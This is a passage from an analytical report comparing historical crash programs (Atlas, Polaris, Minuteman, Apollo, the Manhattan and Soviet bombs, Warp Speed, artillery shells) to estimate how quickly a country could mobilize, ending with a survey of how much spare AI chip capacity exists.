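In 1956 and 1957 the Eisenhower administration was trying to cut military spending. Officials rejected a missile budget of $1.672 billion for fiscal year 1958 and eventually accepted $1.335 billion. In July 1957 the Defense Department moved to cut contractors' overtime from 13.8 percent of hours worked to 8 percent. A few weeks later Eisenhower agreed to a lower priority for Titan, the second ICBM, and suspended production plans for the intermediate-range missiles. Atlas kept its priority, but its schedule had slipped.

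| Plan | First missiles | Larger force |
|---|---|---|
| March 1954 | Four by mid-1958 | 20 launch sites by mid-1960 |
| December 1955 | – | 120 missiles at three bases by January 1960 |
| November 1956 | – | Four Atlas and four Titan squadrons by March 1961 |
| October 5, 1957 | Three Atlas launchers by July 1959 | Four Atlas squadrons by October 1961, four Titan squadrons by October 1962 |
| December 12, 1957 | – | Nine Atlas squadrons by July 1962 |
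| What happened | Three Atlas missiles on alert in October 1959 | Fourth Atlas squadron in service in March 1961 |

The Air Force drew up the October 1957 plan before Sputnik, and the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, approved it the day after the launch. The first missiles went on alert three months later than the plan required, so Sputnik did not obviously speed them up. It had more effect on later squadrons. The fourth was ready seven months ahead of the October plan, in the month set by the 1956 plan, so the rush after Sputnik in effect recovered the time lost to the budget cuts.

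Sputnik also led the Air Force to expand its Atlas force from the four squadrons it had planned to 13. By 1959 Atlas was an $8 billion project with 33,000 workers. Only about a quarter of the money went to designing and developing the missile, and most of the rest went to launch sites.

### Explorer 1

In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite. The Army offered Redstone, a rocket from Wernher von Braun's team, many of whom had built the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. The Air Force offered Atlas but hoped the White House would turn it down, because a satellite would distract the missile engineers. Officials chose Vanguard, a less developed rocket from the Naval Research Laboratory. The historian Walter McDougall, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that they passed over Redstone because the Soviets could have used von Braun's past as propaganda.

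In September 1956 the Army flew a Jupiter C, a Redstone with extra upper stages, to a height of nearly 700 miles. Its last stage was a dummy. With a working one, the Army might have put a satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik, but it did not have permission to try.

On November 8, 1957, the Defense Department gave the Army permission to launch a satellite. Vanguard exploded at launch on December 6. On January 31, 1958, the Army's Jupiter C carried Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit, 84 days after the Army received permission and 119 days after Sputnik. The Army already had the rocket and the people who knew how to fly it, so a change of policy was enough to put them to use.

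Even with permission to launch, the United States still lacked a rocket that could carry a heavy satellite. Explorer 1 weighed about 31 pounds, compared with 184 for Sputnik. In December 1958, more than 14 months after Sputnik, the Air Force put a whole four-ton Atlas into orbit, though almost all of that weight was empty rocket.

### Polaris

Polaris was a missile that a submarine could launch from underwater. It used solid fuel, which is safer at sea than liquid oxygen and kerosene. At a Navy conference in the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller predicted that a one-megaton warhead small enough for such a missile would be possible within five years. He asked why the Navy would "use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system", in effect telling it to design the missile around a warhead that did not yet exist. The Navy created the Polaris program that December, and in August 1957 the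 government assigned the warhead to Teller's laboratory at Livermore, California.

The original plan for Polaris was to have the first missiles ready in 1963 and the full system in 1965. After Sputnik, the defense secretary asked for warheads by October 1960. The first Polaris submarine, the USS George Washington, successfully launched a missile in July 1960 and left on its first patrol with 16 missiles on November 15.

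Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes the first Polaris patrol as five years ahead of schedule, but that compares the patrol with the planned date for the full system. The Navy was two to three years ahead of the planned date for the first missiles, which is still a large gain and much more than Sputnik produced for Atlas. Polaris was less than a year old when Sputnik went up, so most of its schedule could still change, while Atlas had already begun test flights.

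The Navy also avoided building a submarine from scratch by converting two attack submarines it had already planned, one just begun and the other not yet started, according to Steeljaw Scribe's naval history blog post *Forty-Six Years Ago Today…* (2006). It ordered the change in December 1957 and accepted later delivery of the attack submarines. One of the two conversions became the George Washington. Without them, the missile might well have been ready before there was a submarine to carry it.

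### Minuteman

Minuteman was the only one of the three missile programs that the government approved after Sputnik. Atlas crews had to load liquid oxygen just before launch, so early missiles could take up to two hours to fuel. Minuteman's solid fuel stayed inside the missile, which could be kept in an underground silo and launched almost immediately. In February 1958, Air Force officers presented the idea to Defense Secretary Neil McElroy, who approved it within 48 hours.

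They could persuade him so quickly partly because others had already solved several of the hardest problems. Solid fuel was too weak for an ICBM in 1954. *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) traces Minuteman to a study phase in 1955, and the Air Force started a small research program on solid fuel in 1956. By 1958 chemists had developed fuel that could sit in a silo for a year or more without cracking, and engineers had built gyroscopes that could run continuously for two to three years. The Air Force also adapted technology from Polaris. Minuteman therefore took between four and a half and eight years, depending on the delivery date used and whether the count starts at the approval or the first study.

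When the approval came, Time magazine reported a target of 50 to 60 missiles in place by July 1962. Construction of the first base, in Montana, began in March 1961. The first missile went on alert there on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Air Force took over the first two flights of ten missiles that December, and declared the first squadron of 50 operational on February 28, 1963. It had planned to deploy 50 missiles in 53 months, but took 60 months.

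An overrun of about 13 percent is small for a new weapon, but the first alert date makes the program look slightly faster than it was. Boeing's technicians had not finished testing when the head of Strategic Air Command told the local commander to find a way to make the missiles launchable (Hallsell, 2022, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*). The local commander's crews improvised, and nobody was entirely sure that the system would work.

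Minuteman kept closer to its planned schedule than to its planned size. In 1958 the Air Force talked of building 3,000 to 4,000 missiles, with an estimated cost of $3.5 billion for 4,000. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, authorized 1,000. Minuteman still made Atlas obsolete, and the Air Force had retired every Atlas missile by the end of 1965.

### Developing and building at the same time

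In July 1954 Brigadier General Bernard Schriever took charge of a new Air Force organization near Los Angeles to develop the ICBM. He worked outside the normal channels for buying weapons and reported directly to the Air Force secretary. In November 1955 the Defense Department approved procedures that cut the number of authorities reviewing his plans from 42 to 10. Schriever's position resembled that of Leslie Groves in the Manhattan Project, except that his funding was limited. He could settle technical disputes quickly, but he could not prevent the budget cuts of 1956 and 1957.

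Schriever managed the program by a method called concurrency. The usual way to develop a weapon is to design it, test it, order production, build bases and then train crews. Schriever's organization started all of these early and gave each team a date by which its part had to be ready. In simplified form:

Time in sequence = design + testing + production + bases

Time with full overlap ≈ longest of these + time spent redoing work

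If each of the four steps took two years, a program that did them in order would take eight years. If the steps fully overlapped and redoing work added a year, it would take three. Real programs fall in between, because engineers can't test a missile before they have designed most of it.

The drawback is that a late change to one part may force other teams to change what they have already built. If a fuel pump vibrates too much, for example, engineers may have to alter the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead. In 1959 five Atlas missiles failed in a row about six months before the planned operational date, when launch sites were already under construction. Later, explosions during fueling operations destroyed four silos.

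Schriever also followed the Manhattan Project in paying for an alternative in case the main design failed. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) explains that scientists feared Atlas might collapse under stress because its thin steel tanks kept their shape only through internal pressure. The Air Force ordered the more conventional Titan in October 1955. The fear proved unfounded. Titan did not enter service until the spring of 1962, two and a half years after Atlas, so it would have been a slow replacement.

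Concurrency suited Atlas because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the missile required little new research. The engines came from Navaho, the winged missile, and were already close to their final form, although engineers changed the fuel from alcohol to kerosene to get more thrust per pound. Navaho never entered service, but the Air Force's spending on it saved Atlas and the intermediate-range Thor a good deal of time. The hardest new problem was keeping the warhead from burning up as it reentered the atmosphere. H. Julian Allen, a government aerodynamicist, had already calculated that a blunt shape would survive, and a test rocket supplied the missing data.

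The Navy set up a Special Projects Office for Polaris, under Rear Admiral William Raborn. It became famous for a planning method called PERT, short for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners break a project into linked tasks and make three guesses about how long each will take:

Expected time = (shortest + 4 × most likely + longest) / 6

In PERT, if a task will most likely take four months but might take as few as two or as many as 12, its expected time is five months. Planners add up the expected times along each chain of tasks, and the longest chain shows when the project should finish. By 1964 there were almost 1,000 books and articles about PERT, and many people credited it with the success of Polaris.

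Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist, found little sign that anyone had used PERT. In interviews from his 1972 book, quoted by Laufer and Russell (2014), contractors said they had not used the PERT data and thought the Navy's engineers had. The engineers thought the program evaluators had, the evaluators thought the officers stationed at the factories had, and the officers said it must have been someone else. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky 1972) concluded that PERT protected the program from outside interference as much as it helped to manage it. Visitors who saw computers and colored charts assumed that the office had everything under control, and auditors left it alone.

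PERT is therefore a poor explanation for the speed of Polaris, though the freedom it helped to win may have mattered a lot. A government that copied the charts without that freedom would probably gain little. Lenfle and Loch (2017) suggest in *Has Megaproject management lost its way* that some managerial methods of the 1940s and 1950s might not work as well today, because large projects then served clear national priorities and had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

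### Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech. The Soviet Union also tried to land people on the Moon but failed.

Explorer 1 had needed little more than permission to launch, but in 1961 nobody had a rocket or spacecraft that could take people to the Moon. NASA, the civilian space agency, did not choose a way to get there until July 1962, when it decided to send a small lander down from a larger craft that would stay in lunar orbit. It signed a contract for the lander later that year. The Saturn V Moon rocket first flew in November 1967. A fire during a ground test had killed three astronauts that January, and NASA did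 not fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968.

Some of the work had started before Kennedy's speech. NASA had ordered development of the Saturn V's main engine in January 1959, for example. It also used missiles to launch its earlier flights. An Atlas took John Glenn into orbit in February 1962, and the two-person Gemini missions, on which astronauts practiced techniques for Apollo, used a version of Titan II. NASA gained years of experience from these flights while it waited for the larger rocket.

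NASA's spending peaked in fiscal year 1966 at about $5.9 billion. Around 400,000 people worked on the program at its height, most of them for contractors. That was more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

Sources put Apollo's peak share of the economy at either about 0.4 percent or about 0.8 percent, apparently because the lower figure covers only Apollo and the higher one covers all of NASA. Apollo's own budget in 1966 was about $3 billion, or just under 0.4 percent of GDP, which matches the Congressional Research Service's figure. NASA's total spending was nearly 0.8 percent, the figure Berg and Ho used for their AI estimate. On the narrower measure, Apollo's peak share was about the same as the Manhattan Project's, and an AI program of that size would cost about half of what Berg and Ho assumed. The true cost of reaching the Moon was probably between the two, since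 Gemini and much of NASA's other work also supported Apollo.

### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Within months, according to the National Park Service, journalists and intelligence analysts were warning that the Soviet lead could reach 16 to one by 1960. Defense Department experts later predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 400 long-range missiles by mid-1963, roughly twice the American number. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by saying that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

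By 1961 the United States was ahead. American spy satellites found about six Soviet ICBMs that year. The R-7, the missile that had launched Sputnik, was so large and awkward that the Soviets deployed only a few.

Schriever said in Time's *A Decade of Deadly Birds* (1964) that the Soviets had been at least a year ahead in developing an ICBM, and that the predicted missile gap failed to appear only because they did not build as many missiles as they could have. If he was right, American analysts judged the Soviet Union's latent capacity fairly well but wrongly assumed that the Soviets would use it. He was probably right about the early lead, since the Soviets successfully tested the first ICBM in August 1957. But the forecasts that they would build hundreds of missiles were still badly wrong.

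The urgency behind the American buildup therefore rested partly on a false estimate. The buildup produced some weapons of little lasting value. The Air Force resumed deploying the Thor and Jupiter intermediate-range missiles and planned to have the first Thor squadron operational by the end of 1958. It handed that squadron to Britain's Royal Air Force in June 1959 and retired the last missiles of both types in 1963. The buildup continued even after satellites had disproved the missile gap, when McNamara authorized the force of 1,000 Minutemen. Government insiders had been alarmed well before the public. American radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests, and Neufeld suggests that defense officials were less surprised by Sputnik than many writers have claimed.

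### Starting the clock at Sputnik

Measuring every program from Sputnik gives a misleading picture of how quickly the United States could act.

| First output | Go-ahead date | Time from Sputnik | Time from go-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 in orbit, January 1958 | November 1957 | 4 months | 12 weeks |
| Atlas on alert, October 1959 | May 1954 | 2 years 1 month | 5 years 5 months |
| First Polaris patrol, November 1960 | December 1956 | 3 years 1 month | 3 years 11 months |
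| First Minuteman on alert, October 1962 | February 1958 | 5 years 1 month | 4 years 8 months |
| Apollo 11 on the Moon, July 1969 | May 1961 | 11 years 9 months | 8 years 2 months |

Measuring development time from Sputnik causes the largest error for Atlas. The crash program took more than five years, but counting from Sputnik could make it seem that a frightened country can produce an ICBM in two. Even the five-year figure leaves out Convair's work since 1946 and the Navaho engines. For Polaris, counting from Sputnik omits only ten months of earlier work, but in those months the Navy chose solid fuel and the government assigned the warhead.

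For Minuteman and Apollo, counting from Sputnik instead overstates the development time, because it includes the months or years before leaders approved them. A follower that waited for a "Sputnik moment" in AI would also have to allow time for approval, unless it already had a program under way.

Minuteman is probably the closest comparison for a follower that begins a new design with experienced contractors and most of the technical problems solved. It took three years from approval to first flight and five years from approval to the first 50 missiles. The program had money available, and it had the highest national priority from September 1959.

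## Checking the famous cases against slow, failed and follower programs

People still study the wartime buildup, the Manhattan Project and the American missile programs largely because they all worked. This creates selection bias, in which the way people choose cases affects the answer they get. Someone who reads only about successful programs will find a success rate of 100 percent, whatever the true rate. The average duration will also look too short, because a program that a government cancels in its twelfth year has no completion date to include.

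Nuclear weapons are a good case for measuring this bias because scholars have tried to list every attempt to build them. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders decided to build a bomb rather than just explore the idea. Ten succeeded, governments abandoned six after 6 to 33 years, and Iran's was unresolved when Hymans wrote. The United States took three years from decision to first test, the shortest time, while the ten successes averaged about ten years. Treating the Manhattan Project as typical would therefore make a forecast too optimistic by a factor of about three, even before accounting for the failures.

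Later projects did worse, although the science was no longer secret. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. If the starting date made no difference, all seven early projects would be among the ten successes only about one time in a hundred. Hymans warns that the start and end dates are unreliable, but finds the same trend in other lists.

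In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames management for slow and failed nuclear weapons programs. In successful projects, scientists and engineers controlled their own work, while in many later ones political leaders kept interfering. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. China was poorer and in political turmoil, but the general in charge of its program deferred to his experts, and it tested a bomb after nine years, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans therefore rejects the common claim that more than 40 countries have the latent capacity to build a bomb within a few years.

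Hymans quotes two veterans of the American nuclear program, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who take the opposite view that any well-industrialized country could build a nuclear weapon in less than three years. The historical record can't settle the matter, because Germany and Japan, which would probably be among the fastest, have not tried since 1945. Their absence makes the recent record look slower than it would if they had taken part.

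### The German uranium project

German chemists discovered fission, and the German army took over the country's uranium research in September 1939. At that time, the American government had committed only $1,500 to fission research. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) counts about 20 experimental reactors in Germany and about 60 in the United States. None of the German reactors sustained a chain reaction.

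The United States and Germany had similar expectations for the bomb but acted on them differently. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs in three or four years, and German physicists privately made a similar guess. On December 5, with German troops stuck outside Moscow, the German army's head of research told the institutes that uranium work had to promise a definite use in the foreseeable future. The next day, American officials put the physicist Arthur Compton in charge of developing reactors.

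The German army cut its funding later that month. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not make a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved a few building projects, including a bunker for a reactor. The program employed about 70 scientists at its peak and had a budget of around $2 million, a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost.

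The German program also misjudged graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, so the Germans turned to heavy water, which was very hard to get. Enrico Fermi later built the first working reactor with graphite. A larger German program might have had a second team to check Bothe's measurement.

Germany never gave its bomb project the go-ahead, so the case can't show how long a German bomb would have taken. Speer later wrote that a bomb would have needed all of the country's production resources and would not have been ready before 1947. The case is more useful as a warning that, between alarm and go-ahead, a government with good scientists and a reasonable forecast can still decide that three or four years is too long to wait.

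### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese program to build intelligent computers. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and planned to demonstrate them in a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts the initiative's spending at about $100 million a year until 1993 and describes its goal as what people now call AGI. The initiative produced some useful computer hardware and software, but nothing close to general intelligence.

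Levin and Maas think DARPA started too early, before anyone knew a route to the goal. They argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national output on nuclear physics in 1932 and still probably not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to divide up the work.

By late 1941, physicists did know a route to plutonium. Two weeks after taking charge of reactor work, Compton set targets of a chain reaction by October 1942, a pilot plutonium plant by October 1943 and useful amounts of plutonium by the end of 1944. According to Reed, these dates held up reasonably well, and the project missed each by only a month or two. Compton's ability to set such a schedule three years ahead is good evidence that the route was already known.

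DARPA lacked both the methods and the computers. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could do about 1.9 billion operations a second. At that speed, GPT-4's training run would have taken around 350 million years. No plausible budget could have bought enough Crays to close that gap.

Strategic Computing is still a weak test of what large spending can achieve, because its budget was at most 0.003 percent of GDP, less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. A program a hundred times larger would probably have failed too, but the evidence for this comes from the state of computing at the time, not from anything DARPA tried.

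Knowing how to reach a goal doesn't guarantee speed either. Levin and Maas note that the Human Genome Project took 13 years, at the equivalent of $400 million a year, and that the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory took 19 years at less than $33 million a year. Both succeeded, but no government thought its security depended on finishing them sooner.

### Artillery shells since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created a sudden demand for 155 mm shells, the standard ammunition for American howitzers. The US Army knew how to make them, and Congress provided money. The Army spent $4.5 billion on production between the invasion and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026).

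Output was about 14,000 shells a month at the start, and the Army aimed for 100,000 by October 2025. Output reached 40,000 in 2024 but was still at that level a year later (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025). In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief expected to miss the deadline by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). In March 2026 output was 36,000 a month (Breaking Defense, *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*, 2026). It had risen about 2.6-fold in four years, whereas total US munitions output rose 20-fold in the three years after 1940.

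Army Times (2026) reports that most of the shortfall was in the shells' steel bodies, which the Pentagon's inspector general identified as the limiting factor.

| Plant making shell bodies | Monthly target | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |

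The Army ordered the Mesquite plant from General Dynamics in late 2022. Hoping to save time, the Army accepted an unproven production process because the equipment was already available. The company began missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in 2024 and cost the Army $469 million, but by March 2026 it had made no usable shell bodies. The Army now hopes for 20,000 a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from suppliers that should be ready by December 2028, almost seven years after the invasion of Ukraine.

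The four plants together made 46,000 bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Either the figures cover slightly different periods or another step, possibly the supply of propelling charges, was also holding up production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army had restarted production of an older type of ammunition because the newer one depended on imported nitrocellulose. By October 2026 the Army was also looking for more companies to make howitzer barrels, amid concern that the government's only barrel plant could not keep up (Peck 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*).

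The comparison with the 1940s is somewhat unfair to the modern Army. The Army spent less than 0.005 percent of GDP a year on shells, the country was not at war with Russia, and civilian car production continued. But the case shows that a proven design and several billion dollars can't quickly replace missing plants.

Air-defense interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, may become a similar case. The war with Iran strained American stocks, and in June 2026 President Trump used a Cold War-era law to increase weapon supplies, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). It is too early to measure the result.

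### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop and make Covid-19 vaccines, was much faster. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, seven months later. Manufacturers had delivered 300 million doses in the United States by about the end of April 2021, although officials had originally hoped for that many by January.

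Much of the scientific work was already complete. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, since the 1990s. In 2005 they reported that a chemical change made the molecule far less likely to cause harmful inflammation. Others had studied related coronaviruses and learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, two months before Warp Speed began.

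The government backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, and it paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Three of the six were in use within ten months. Officials accepted that some of the money would be wasted, as Manhattan Project officials had when they pursued several routes to bomb material.

The slowest step before authorization was the final trial, in which half the volunteers received a placebo and researchers waited for people to catch the disease:

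Weeks needed = cases needed / (people given the placebo × weekly infection rate)

Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, so around 15,000 received the placebo. If 0.1 percent of them fell ill each week, the trial would record 15 cases a week and need ten weeks to reach 150. Spending more to enroll more volunteers could shorten the wait, and the surge of infections that autumn happened to shorten it further.

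Warp Speed is also subject to selection bias, because a list of fast vaccine programs would leave out failures such as the search for an AIDS vaccine. In April 1984 the US health secretary said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The effort was urgent and eventually well funded, but HIV changes quickly and hides inside the immune system, and four decades later there was still no vaccine.

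### The Soviet bomb

A follower has the advantage of knowing that the thing can be done. The Soviet Union also had spies' reports on the American bomb. Its intelligence services learned of Western bomb research in September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to The Independent. Stalin ordered a full effort within weeks of Hiroshima, and his scientists set out to copy the American design. They tested their bomb on August 29, 1949.

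| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to go-ahead | 17 months (July 1941 to December 1942) | A few weeks (August 1945) |
| First chain reaction to first test | 2 years 7 months (December 1942 to July 1945) | About 2 years 8 months (end of 1946 to August 1949) |
| Alarm to first test | 4 years | 4 years |

The Soviets saved most of the time the Americans had spent deciding whether to build a bomb. They could also avoid some approaches that had failed, such as the plutonium gun, and concentrate on one type of bomb. Reed notes that even their first experimental reactor followed a stolen Hanford design. But they saved no time between the first chain reaction and the bomb test, because they still had to build large reactors and a chemical plant, and then wait for plutonium.

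The Soviets had to get uranium, which the Americans and British had been buying up around the world. Soviet search teams found a large stock in defeated Germany, and by Soviet accounts this saved at least a year. Soviet industry also had to learn to make very pure graphite and uranium metal.

The Soviet economy was recovering from a devastating war, so a follower with a stronger economy might have been faster. But a Soviet laboratory had been working on the problem since 1943, so the four-year figure leaves out some preparation. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

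Americans greatly underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, US intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date, Leslie Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. A decade later, Americans overestimated the Soviets instead, expecting hundreds of missiles that did not exist.

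### The Soviet Moon program

The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and the first person into space when the race to the Moon began. But it did not commit to landing a person there until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and it still hoped to do so by 1968.

The Soviet Moon program's chief rocket designers disagreed about what to build. Sergei Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, but Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, refused to build them. Korolev turned to a firm that made aircraft engines. The rocket engines it built were smaller, so his Moon rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them in its first stage. The program had no test stand large enough to fire the whole stage on the ground, so engineers had to find its faults in flight.

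The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. The second attempt destroyed the launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. The government halted the program in 1974.

The Soviet Union had copied the American atomic bomb in four years, and its leaders still had strong formal authority during the Moon race. But its Moon program had less money than Apollo and less support from the top than the bomb project, and leaders failed to unite the rival design bureaus. It also had no stolen design for a working Moon rocket to copy. The Soviet Union lost much of its reason to go once the Americans landed first, whereas an atomic bomb was still worth having after the Americans had built one. A follower may be slow because it has lost interest, so its pace after the leader succeeds can be a poor measure of its ability.

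### Comparing the cases

The table puts the programs side by side, with Atlas representing the American missile and space programs.

| Program | Go-ahead | First output | Output at scale | Slowest step | Prior investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US munitions | June 1940 | End of 1941, from new ammunition plants (18 months) | Late 1943 | Equipping new plants and raising their output | Idle industry, foreign orders, aircraft designs |
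| Manhattan Project | December 1942 | July 1945 (2 years 7 months) | Not reached in wartime | Making bomb material | US and British research since 1939 |
| Atlas missile | May 1954 | October 1959 (5 years 5 months) | End of 1962 | Flight tests and launch sites | Convair's designs, Navaho's engines |
| German uranium project | Never | None | None | Deciding to commit | Discovery of fission, leading physicists |
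| Strategic Computing | 1983 | No general AI by 1993 | None | Finding methods that worked | Academic AI research |
| US 155 mm shells | Late 2022 | Already in production | Not reached by March 2026 | Making shell bodies | A few old plants |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | December 2020 (7 months) | April 2021 | Final trials, then manufacturing | Decades of RNA and virus research |
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 (4 years) | Early 1950s | Making plutonium | Wartime research, espionage |
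| Soviet Moon landing | August 1964 | None | None | Building a reliable rocket | Early lead in spaceflight |
| Chinese bomb | 1955 | 1964 (9 years) | After 1964 | Enriching uranium | Soviet technical help |
| Iraqi bomb | 1982 | None | None | Enriching uranium | Research reactor, foreign suppliers |

Every program here that produced something new within five years, including Warp Speed and the Soviet bomb, built on a lot of earlier work. But that seems to make speed possible without making it likely, since Germany and the Soviet Moon program also had excellent earlier work and neither reached its goal.

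Command authority predicts success less well than the American cases suggest. Saddam Hussein could give orders as freely as Stalin and Mao, but he never got a bomb and they did. The difference may be, as Hymans argues, whether the person in charge used that power to clear obstacles for the engineers or to overrule them.

The distinction between knowledge and production is probably the most useful one for judging how quickly a follower can catch up. The Soviets gained a lot from stolen designs but still spent as long as the Americans on the industrial stage. The US Army knew exactly how to make a shell but could not triple its shell output in four years. An estimate of a follower's timeline should therefore start with what the follower must physically make or buy, and subtract time for borrowed knowledge only from the steps that a lack of that knowledge would have delayed.

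These comparisons do not amount to a statistical result. Even if three programs had been picked at random, all three would succeed one time in eight if the true success rate were 50 percent. The other eight cases add less evidence than eight random, independent ones would, because they were chosen for contrast and several are connected. The Soviet bomb, for example, was partly a copy of the American one. Five yes-or-no features, such as spare capacity or a known route, can combine in 32 ways, so 11 programs leave most combinations untested.

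Hindsight also affects how people describe the cases. In 1942, the Manhattan Project's own advisers could not tell which of four processes would succeed, but because the project worked, it is easy to say now that it had a known route. If the N1 had flown, historians might now say the same about the Soviet Moon program. A fairer test would be to classify each program using only what its leaders knew on the go-ahead date. Anyone estimating a future mobilization also has to work without knowing the outcome.

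## How much spare AI capacity exists in chips, data centers and power

Very few AI chips are idle. In 1940 American steel mills had spare capacity and many workers were unemployed, but at the end of 2026 AI companies are waiting for chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand that April, even with record spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the early months of the year. Extra compute for a new purpose must therefore come from chips already in use or chips not yet made.

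Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Between 12 and 16 million were running, and the rest were in transit to data centers or awaiting installation.

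### Moving chips from customers to research

A car plant needed new tools before it could make aircraft parts because its machines cut and pressed particular shapes. An AI chip does arithmetic, and software determines its purpose. To move a group of chips from serving customers to training a model, engineers stop sending them customers' requests, load different software and copy the training data to the site. If the chips have fast connections and the engineers have already tested the software, the switch should take hours or days, compared with months for a factory.

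Chips scattered across many sites are easier to use for serving customers than for training a large model. A small group of chips can answer a customer's request without help from the others. In a large training run, thousands of chips adjust the same set of numbers and have to exchange results constantly. Chips in different cities exchange them more slowly, which leaves the processors waiting. Researchers can more easily use scattered chips for small experiments that run separately.

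Chips also differ in design. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of rewriting before it runs well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a company with all three can't simply add up their capacity. Hardware is improving especially fast at serving customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for basic arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If demand stopped growing, a developer might therefore be able to serve the same customers with fewer chips and free the rest for other work.

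The company that rents a chip, rather than its owner, often decides how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes OpenAI's rentals as mostly long-term contracts. OpenAI can move its rented chips from serving customers to research at any time, but another developer can't rent them until the contract ends unless OpenAI agrees. xAI made such an agreement in 2026, when it arranged to rent its rival Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal costs Anthropic up to $15 billion a year and gave it more compute without anyone having to build a new site.

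Lost revenue is probably the biggest obstacle to moving chips from serving customers to training. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, it would lose income that helps pay for the chips, and many customers would switch to a competitor. A company could do this for a few weeks to finish an important training run, but doing it for a year would require very patient investors or a government willing to cover the losses.

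### How much compute redirecting could release

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The figures for the labs inside Google and Meta are very uncertain because neither company reveals how it divides its chips. DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

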